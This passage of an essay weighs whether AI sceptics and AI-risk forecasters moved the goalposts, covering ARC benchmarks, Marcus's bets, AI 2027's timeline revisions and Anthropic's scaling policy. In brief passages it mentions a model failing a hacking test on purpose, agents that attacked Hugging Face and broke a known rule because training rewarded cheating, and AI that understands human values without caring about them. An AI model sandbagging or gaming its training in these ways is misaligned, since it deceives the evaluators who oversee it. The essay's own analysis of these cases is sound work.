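The sceptic's confidence must fall from 80% to 40% after a pass, and it rises to 90% after a failure. A pass changes it more because the sceptic expected a pass less. The average of the two new figures, weighted by how often each result should occur, is the original 80% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%). Whatever numbers the sceptic chooses, if a failure would raise their confidence, a pass has to lower it, so nobody can treat failures as evidence and passes as irrelevant.

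*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites that score and o4-mini's inability to play hangman among the evidence against AGI in the very near future. That was reasonable in 2025, but anyone who made this argument has to count a later score of 95.8% on the same test as evidence in the other direction, even if they think it weak.

The sceptic in the example might respond to a pass by saying that the test was easier than they had realised. Suppose they raise their estimate of the chance that a model without the ability would pass from 10% to 40%. After the pass, they would still be about 73% confident that the model lacks the ability. But with the new estimate, a failure would have raised their confidence only to about 86%, so they must also give up some of what they had concluded from earlier failures. If they raise the estimate to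 60%, neither a pass nor a failure should change their confidence, so they can conclude nothing from the earlier failures.

A sceptic may, however, discount a new pass and still count old failures if there is evidence that the test's questions leaked into training data, such as Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colours. A leak makes a model without the ability more likely to pass, but failures from before the leak are still just as informative. Likewise, if a pass on a hacking test would increase risk critics' alarm, a failure should reduce it at least a little, unless they think a model with the ability would be as likely to fail as one without the ability, perhaps because it would fail on purpose.

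### Neptune and the epicycles

People rarely write their probabilities down, so others usually can't check whether they have changed them honestly. *Summits and Goalposts* suggests a more practical guide from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Defenders of a theory can almost always adjust it to fit contrary evidence. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only account for past failures.

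Nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Earlier astronomers who believed everything circled the Earth had dealt with observations that didn't fit by adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones. The additions fitted the movements already recorded but did not lead to discoveries like Neptune.

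Astronomers later reused the Neptune argument to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the oddity. Proposing Vulcan was fair, even though it was wrong, because astronomers knew where to look for the planet and the proposal could fail.

*Summits and Goalposts* considers the ARC series progressive, and the record mostly supports this. In January 2026 the foundation announced in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that its next test would require exploration, planning, memory and working out one's own goals. This implied that models which did well on static puzzles would do badly on interactive ones, and in March they did. But the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low first scores are partly a result of the design and are less impressive than a correct prediction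 about something it had no control over.

ARC Prize also made a riskier prediction, that even when AI could solve the games, it would need many more actions than people. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that its prediction had been wrong and that Astra had reached human efficiency by the foundation's measure. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add that caveat in response to the result.

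The foundation now wants to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. That is fair, since its stated aim is to measure whatever gap between AI and people remains. But ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months before a model came close to a perfect score in at least one setup. So if scores on the fourth version also start near zero, they will be weaker evidence of a lasting limit than the first version's low scores were.

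### Four questions to ask of any revision

1. Did the person state the new criterion before they knew the result? Chollet criticised the Turing test more than five years before GPT-4.5 passed it, so his objection cannot be an excuse for that pass. A criterion that someone announces the week after a pass may still be right, but it needs independent support.

2. Did they admit that a model had met the old criterion, and say how far this changed their view? ARC Prize did so for efficiency. Someone who quietly stops mentioning a test has kept their confidence without paying for it.

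3. Could the new criterion go against them? "Real understanding" cannot, unless its defender names something that a system without understanding would fail to do. Kapoor and colleagues take such a risk by planning to repeat their expert review of AI-written research papers with better models.

4. Would they let the other side make the same move? A sceptic who discounts Astra's 99.9% because OpenAI's software helped the model remember must let a risk critic discount GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the official software made it forget.

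## Have sceptics of AI ability moved the goalposts?

Alexander set out the charge in *My Bet* in June 2022. In his account, a company releases a model that does amazing things. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that they need true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the objectors find slightly harder ones. To judge the charge, we need to know what each sceptic predicted and how they responded to the result.

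### Trophies, keys and grape juice

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2 by giving it the start of a passage to continue. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. When keys were left in a pub, it gave their location as "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Marcus concluded that the attempt to learn everything from data had so far failed, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. When GPT-3 came out later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried it on new questions. In one test, GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a passage in which a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice.

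Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the questions that earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 questions. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he reported that a five-year-old scored 73% on the same questions and the model scored 63%, a gap of about one and a half questions out of 15.

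Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only questions that an older model had got wrong, so the test could show where the newer model had improved but not where it had got worse. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly. It will miss about ten, and if someone asks only those ten again, it will get about five right. Its score on those ten rises from zero to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. When Davis compared the two versions on the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller improvement, with fewer wild answers but some new mistakes. He and Marcus had also been selective when they compiled that set, leaving out questions that a game running on GPT-3 had answered sensibly, so their list exaggerated how often the model failed.

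Later models made the flaw unimportant for questions this simple. In his reply to Pinker's open letter, Alexander wrote that GPT-4 had no trouble adding two and one, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Marcus's 2020 advice to look for a different approach also now looks mistaken, since companies got from GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely by making the same kind of network bigger and training it on more data.

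### Did Marcus mean the questions or the kind of question?

A day after Alexander's post, Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the individual questions had never been the point. He and Davis had listed six classes of failure: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He accepted that a newer model was more likely to get any given question right, but saw "zero qualitative change" because, in his view, the models still had no internal model of the world. "The overall goalposts have remained the same", he wrote, and referred readers to *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. He added that he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world.

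Alexander had already accepted part of this defence. If someone complained that the chatbot ELIZA says hello again in the middle of a conversation, a programmer could fix that, and ELIZA would still not be intelligent. So Marcus wasn't proved wrong when models stopped failing on each of his examples within a year or two. But Alexander argued that the examples didn't support Marcus's conclusion either. GPT-2 had about a billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 about 100 billion. By a guess that Alexander himself called irresponsible, the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion. If a system a thousandth the size of a brain reasons badly, but better than one a hundred-thousandth the size, that gives little reason to think a bigger one will fail.

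Marcus did not move the goalposts on this point, since he had published his standard in advance, but that standard makes it hard for him to lose. He offered to bet Alexander that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Suppose two testers can try 500 questions in a day. If the model fails 40% of them, they find 200 failures. If the failure rate then falls fortyfold, to 1%, they still find five and can still say that they broke the model.

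A version of the sceptics' claim that is easier to prove wrong would name a fixed test for each class of problems and predict that models will keep doing badly on it for several generations. If a class is hard for a lasting reason, somebody should be able to build such a test. The ARC puzzles came closest to being one, and leading models now do well on all three versions.

Models have improved on only some of Marcus's six classes of problem. Object tracking and non sequiturs are much smaller problems than they were. Some models can now take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which they could not do if they lost track of things as GPT-3 did. Practical reasoning is still uneven, since many models in 2026 advised walking to the car wash. Invention and unreliability, which Marcus considers the most important consequences, have clearly persisted. Models in the 2025 laboratory trial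 gave novices wrong DNA sequences, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack caught several errors by the model they used to read the transcripts. Marcus's claim has been consistent and part of it is still true, but he can no longer say, as he did in 2022, that newer models have solved none of the problems on his list.

Marcus's 2022 claim also covered only language models on their own. He excluded those that developers combine with symbolic systems, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. Today's agents routinely write and run such programs, and he credits much of their progress to this. He made the exception from the start, so it isn't an excuse after the fact. But it means that he could be right about language models on their own and still tell us little about the products companies sell, which are what an attacker would use.

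Marcus thinks AI can be dangerous even if it is unreliable. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), he argued that governments had begun to use "manifestly unreliable" technology in war, and that its mistakes could lead to thousands or even millions of deaths.

### The wall

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, such as language models.) The text was more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

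The following month Marcus tweeted, more specifically, that compositionality *is* the wall. Compositionality is the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, so that a horse riding an astronaut is different from an astronaut riding a horse. Alexander's wager tested this, though he made it with a reader called Vitor rather than with Marcus. Vitor thought that image generators lacked the world model they would need to get such scenes right. One test scene was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

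Alexander first claimed victory in a post called "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" (listed in *Gary Marcus*, an index to his blog). Readers objected that the pictures did not meet the terms, and he withdrew the claim. An OpenAI model had met the terms by the summer of 2025, so image models' difficulty with scenes containing a handful of objects lasted about three years.

Marcus has also said his warning was about scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, quotes his Twitter profile: "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out." The post replies that scaling will run out at some point but clearly hasn't yet. Marcus had a better case than this reply suggests. By late 2024, people in the industry were openly debating whether bigger training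 runs still improved models as much as they once had, and developers were getting more of their gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer.

Marcus's title said that deep learning was hitting a wall. If he meant that text prediction alone would not be enough, he was at least partly right, but reinforcement learning on a neural network is still deep learning. METR's time horizon for leading models has grown nearly 2,000-fold since 2022. The broad prediction failed, and a narrower one about scaling took its place. This is the nearest Marcus comes to moving the goalposts, though a commenter on the LessWrong post says Marcus is willing to admit a mistake when someone points it out without attacking him.

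### Bets with terms

A bet makes it harder to change one's standard later. These are the main ones that Marcus and Alexander offered or made:

| Date | Parties | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Marcus to Elon Musk | Marcus wins if AI in 2029 can do no more than two of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert published proofs into a form a program can check. | Musk did not take the bet. |
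| June 2022 | Marcus to Alexander | Marcus wins if he and Davis find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. | Alexander declined. |
| June 2022 | Alexander and Vitor | Alexander wins if, by June 2025, an image generator with ten attempts per scene can draw three of five described scenes correctly. | Alexander won, after claiming victory too early in 2022. |
| December 2024 | Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of ten things by the end of 2027. They include writing legal briefs without invented cases, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. | Open |

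Several tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage also appeared in his offer to Musk. Marcus therefore kept much the same criteria for two and a half years while the models improved, which is strong evidence against the charge that he changes them whenever a model succeeds. However, the bet's result will be little help in judging danger, because Brundage loses if AI falls short on any three tasks, and a system that cannot write a great book or screenplay may still be very good at breaking into networks.

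Alexander made his own forecasts instead of taking the GPT-4 bet. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another "paradigm shift", so he thought a new idea would probably be necessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said at the time that Alexander's and Marcus's probabilities were much closer than their rhetoric suggested.

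### "Perhaps, though I doubt it"

Pinker joined the argument the same month, in an essay on Aaronson's blog. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes the essay, Aaronson's response and a reply from Pinker. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before ("Perhaps, though I doubt it"), because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them.

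ChatGPT came out five months later. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. People had started to use language models for the work Pinker mentioned, though the incident also supports Marcus's complaint that the models make things up. Pinker agrees with Marcus on this, and says in Air Mail's *Last Enlightenment Man* that this tendency is "built into the architecture" of language models.

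In 2023 Pinker noted that a model could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in between. He also said, in a passage that Alexander quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". He didn't say how to measure improvement, so his prediction is hard to check. But on software tasks, at least, improvement has been exponential so far. METR's time horizon doubled almost eight times in the 37 months between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, or about once every five months.

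Alexander goes too far when he says that Pinker seems to have found it implausible, at each stage, that AI would get more intelligent. Pinker predicted "better and better gadgets". His mistake was to expect separate machines for driving, translating and predicting the shapes of proteins. He asked who would care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter, but companies built general-purpose models that translate, write programs and prove theorems.

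Pinker also defended Marcus and Davis against the charge of moving the goalposts. He saw their questions as probes of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and thought it made no sense to settle that with one fixed test. The amount of training data was also evidence against the hypothesis, since GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks fairly well after three years. He said in advance that even if larger models stopped making the old blunders, this would not show that people think like a GPT, so he has not had to change his standard to keep that view. But this defence applies only to claims about the human mind, not to predictions about what engineers will be able to build.

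### Could we recognise a superintelligence?

Aaronson and Pinker disagreed most about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, while thinking a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and that a thousandfold speed-up is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of possibilities, a search a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten elements longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pinker also argued that thinking faster does not make experiments run faster.

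Aaronson answered that his machine would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts before it was sped up. Recent results in mathematics support Aaronson on the search for theories, since an AI that solves the Navier–Stokes problem is not searching blindly. They don't weaken Pinker's argument about experiments, because mathematical proofs don't require experiments.

In June, Pinker had called the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless for AI. In July he wrote that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it, as they would recognise Superman, but would almost certainly never meet it. He denied that this was "a pre-emptive strategy of Moving the True Scottish Goalposts", a play on the fallacy of protecting a claim by redefining its terms. Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, called the new position a big departure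 from what he had understood Pinker to be saying. It does look like a shift, but it made Pinker's view easier to refute, because a machine could disprove the prediction that we will never meet a superintelligence but not the claim that a term is meaningless.

Pinker has admitted being wrong about language models at least twice. In June 2022 he wrote that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, yet in 2023 he again doubted their progress. In a letter of September 2026 he admitted underestimating the models, and according to IT之家 he had also not foreseen how recklessly companies would release their products. He deserves credit for these admissions, but the first does not seem to have made him more cautious the next time he had doubts. In the 2026 letter he also suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and "I doubt it", with no date or measure,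 does not meet that standard.

Aaronson had been more wrong. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his admission that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He used to think that human-level AI emerging once computers were fast enough was one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard. By mid-2022 he had decided to take a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

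### LeCun's table

LeCun made the most easily tested prediction. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he used the example that everyone knows an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so no model trained only on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

GPT-4 came out 14 months later and got this right. Most of its training text dated from before LeCun's remark, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from people discussing the remark. Stories about spilled drinks and moving furniture imply a lot about how objects behave, and learning these patterns helps a model predict such stories. LeCun had instead assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it.

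LeCun's wider view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be correct. A robot needs to know how hard to push as well as what will happen. He illustrated this view first with the table and recently with the walk to the car wash. But he said that no text-trained model would ever pass the table test, and one did. Unless he has conceded this somewhere less prominent, this is the clearest case of a sceptic replacing a failed prediction with another example.

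In October 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, the Korean news site 아이뉴스24 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, but conceded that mathematics and software development were exceptions.

LeCun's statement about controlling humanity is consistent with what he has said before, and many risk critics would accept it for today's models. He now makes an exception for mathematics and software. AI has most clearly produced new results in those fields, so he was right to adjust his claim to fit the evidence. But with software excluded, the claim that AI only replays human knowledge gives no reassurance about cyberattacks. The claim would also be stronger if he named a field that he expects not to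 become the next exception.

In Seoul LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear, and that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. The second point is in tension with his view that nobody can make these models reliable. Fine-tuning might block most dangerous answers without making an agent safe to run unsupervised. In that case, it doesn't offer much protection against a determined attacker, who needs only one dangerous answer.

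### Many sceptics, one apparent retreat

Alexander's account of the cycle starts with one person, "usually Gary Marcus", and ends with a group of "objectors". This shift makes it easy to think that sceptics have moved the goalposts when no individual has. For example, five sceptics might each name a different task that AI will never do. When a model does the first task, that sceptic admits it and goes quiet, and journalists turn to the other four. After three more successes, the public has heard four failed objections and a fifth that still stands, although none of the sceptics has changed their standard.

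Real sceptics hold different views. Marcus considers current AI dangerous because it is unreliable. LeCun thinks machines will surpass people, but not by this route. Pinker doubts that superintelligence will ever exist. Douglas Hofstadter sided with the unimpressed in the 2022 emails, yet said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become. He had also made a failed prediction, but his mistake was to expect too much of a program. In 1979 he thought that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. The journalist Casey Newton wrote an essay against AI scepticism that largely targeted Marcus. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, which opens with a film line about being reduced to a cultural stereotype. He called some of Newton's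 essay "dead-on" but objected to its portrait of him.

It is therefore unfair to blame one sceptic for another's failed prediction, but the failures can still be evidence against an idea that several of them share. Marcus, Pinker and LeCun all argued that a system trained on text lacks a model of the world and would therefore keep making certain errors. Many of those errors have since disappeared or become much rarer. Either the models have learned more about the world than these sceptics thought possible, or they need that knowledge less often than expected. Either way, the claim that they lack a world model has been a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do.

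## Have those who warn of catastrophe moved the goalposts?

People worried about AI risk have issued many more warnings than predictions. A warning that something might happen is hard to prove wrong, and the public often mistakes it for a prediction that it will happen. Opponents may then treat the warning as a failed prediction, while the people who gave it can always say they only called the event possible.

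### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. The company said people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It also wrote that it was not sure its decision was right and called it an experiment, but newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

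OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used for spam and fake news, not that it could cause mass death. Its caution looks comic now, because in a test by Gary Marcus the model added one trophy to two and got five. The warning was a false alarm about a fairly modest harm, and people later used better models for everything OpenAI had warned about.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Marcus himself. They posed their gravest concerns as questions, such as whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. They gave no date for a catastrophe and did not say that GPT-4's successor would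 cause one. The labs did not agree to a pause.

Companies have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe. If the signatories thought serious danger began just above GPT-4, they were wrong. They can answer that they chose GPT-4 because it was the best model then, and that they wanted time to agree on safety rules. That is a fair reading of the letter, but it means the line marked no particular level of danger. People are likely to stop listening to anyone who proposes a new line at each new leading model without saying what makes that model different.

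### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* is much easier to check, because it gives dates and numbers. In its scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that this timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened.

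Scott Alexander wrote on his blog on publication day that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, later than the scenario, and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So the authors already held the "somewhat longer" medians, which Pinker mocks, before things started to go slowly. But they made them easy to miss. The note that Pinker quotes from the scenario's website dates from November 2025, seven months after publication.

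A forecaster can honestly name a most likely year that is earlier than their median. Suppose they give an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

Several newspapers confused the two in January 2026. The Guardian said in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared its old most likely year with a new median. In the example above, that mistake would make an unchanged forecast look like a two-year delay. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Its forecasts had moved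 later, but by less than the headlines implied.

The following month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. It reached $500 billion two months later in the scenario but six months later in reality, a pace of about a third.

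| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | Two curves, one of them drawn in error | 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, 0.66 times that of the published one |

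Overall, they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The figures differ because some categories contain more predictions than others. If six predictions about computing power were exactly on pace (1.0) and one prediction in each of three other categories were at a pace of 0.4, the mean of the nine predictions would be 0.8, but the mean of the four categories would be 0.55. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average categories, and they have a good reason, since six predictions about computing power will tend to be right or wrong together and so aren't six independent pieces of evidence. But someone has to choose the categories, and here the forecasters were grading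 their own predictions.

The dates depend heavily on which average is used. In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would be over by the summer of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in computing power and staff, and after adjusting for this they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

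In July they added a note saying that newer data put the pace nearer 75%. By August they thought it was between 70% and 90%, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their median dates for AI that automates coding had moved earlier too:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
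| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

News coverage lagged behind these changes. In April, the month the authors moved their dates earlier, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers that they had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032.

The April update gave several reasons for the earlier dates, including new measurements from METR and faster progress than the authors had expected. The most suspect reason is a change to Kokotajlo's threshold for automating coding. He had thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He disclosed the change and gave his reason, but he still changed his standard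 after seeing a result, in a direction that favoured his overall view.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers some time in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They say that their model was wrong and discuss possible reasons.

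Forecasters should move their dates later when progress is slow and earlier when it is fast. These authors also repeatedly published numbers that counted against their own view. Still, a forecast that changes every few months never stays wrong for long, so it is fairer to hold them to each version. If companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has slowed development, the November forecast will have failed, even if the authors have given a new date by then.

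The grading also covers only part of the scenario. Revenue, test scores and time horizons show whether AI is advancing as fast as in the scenario. They provide almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would then kill everyone in mid-2030, which is the part Pinker finds absurd, so even a perfect score for 2025 would not make that ending likely.

### Did they expect AI to misunderstand us?

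The other main accusation concerns the reason for expecting disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote for years about how hard it would be to give an AI human values. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Language models turned out to be quite good at working out what people mean. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should have made MIRI's researchers less worried.

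They replied that he had the wrong worry in mind. They thought any sufficiently capable AI would understand human values, and that the hard part had always been making it care about them. Soares said he didn't particularly recall anyone arguing that an AI would fail to grasp what people value.

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He makes the narrower argument that MIRI considered it hard both to specify what we want and to make an AI want to obey. Solving the first problem would require a function that rates how good or bad any outcome is, in a form people can inspect and use. An AI that understands our values but lies or stays silent doesn't provide this. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get an answer about as sensible as an average person's.

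The earlier texts support him on this. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because the order left out most of what Mickey wanted. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

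But the texts also support MIRI's reply. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that building systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" was not enough, and that people must also deliberately build them to pursue those goals. It compared such systems to humans, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI was therefore arguing well before GPT-4 that a system could understand our goals without caring about them. Its researchers did not invent this worry when the worry about understanding faded, though they now write as if it had been the only one.

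How much they should have changed their minds depends on how hard they thought each problem was. Suppose a researcher believes that survival requires solving both problems and gives each a 50% chance, so the chance of solving both is 25%. If the first turns out to be solved, the chance of solving both rises to 50%, a large change. A researcher who gave the second problem only a 1% chance would go from 0.5% to 1%, and would be almost as frightened as before. MIRI's members hold a view close to the second researcher's, so they could change their minds only slightly and still be consistent. They still should have said that one of the two problems looked easier. Bensinger did concede a related point, that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language so well so early.

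In some newer evidence, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the rule and broke it, as we would expect from MIRI's argument about caring. But if they broke it because training had rewarded cheating, the grader was a badly specified goal, and the older problem of specifying goals may now lie in the scores developers use in training rather than in the instructions people type.

Reviewing his own essay a year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view. He wrote that people in AI safety around 2015 commonly expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly and to a disastrous extreme, and that language models mostly don't behave that way. That remains true of ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for a system that searches much harder than people do for ways to score well, because such a search is more likely to find cases that the people who set the goal overlooked.

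### Promises to stop

Some developers themselves warn of catastrophe and have promised to act when their models become dangerous. If they weaken those promises as the models improve, people can reasonably ask whether the developers believed their own warnings.

Anthropic made the best-known promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrow its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 without this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

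Anthropic gave three main reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

People disagree about how firm the promise was. According to GovAI, the first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have continued under the old policy too. But GovAI notes that the company let people believe the commitment was binding. thezvi thinks the new policy abandons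 many earlier commitments.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, accepts part of the criticism. He writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He had argued for the change for about a year, and says that neither high risk from current models nor a sudden loss of hope in regulation prompted it. He mainly argues that there may be a long period in which a company can't show that its model is safe and can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position in biology for nine months. He thinks a company that paused alone during such a period would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

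That argument is plausible, but the timing counts against Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next major thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from theft by hostile governments. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to do this so soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Less than nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which uses the same measure as the top research threshold in the old policy. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to pause or openly use the exception.

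The announcement may also support the new policy. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely burdensome, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. GovAI gives this as one argument for the change, and thinks openness about real limits is better than a promise the company won't keep. But the admission now triggers much less. For automated research, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals on a public list, which it describes as non-binding.

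Two smaller changes look more like moving the goalposts. First, version 3.0 dropped the old policy's lower research threshold, which a model would reach when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to make a case at that point that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Second, version 3.0 dropped cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability under active assessment, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new text. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability in cyber operations.

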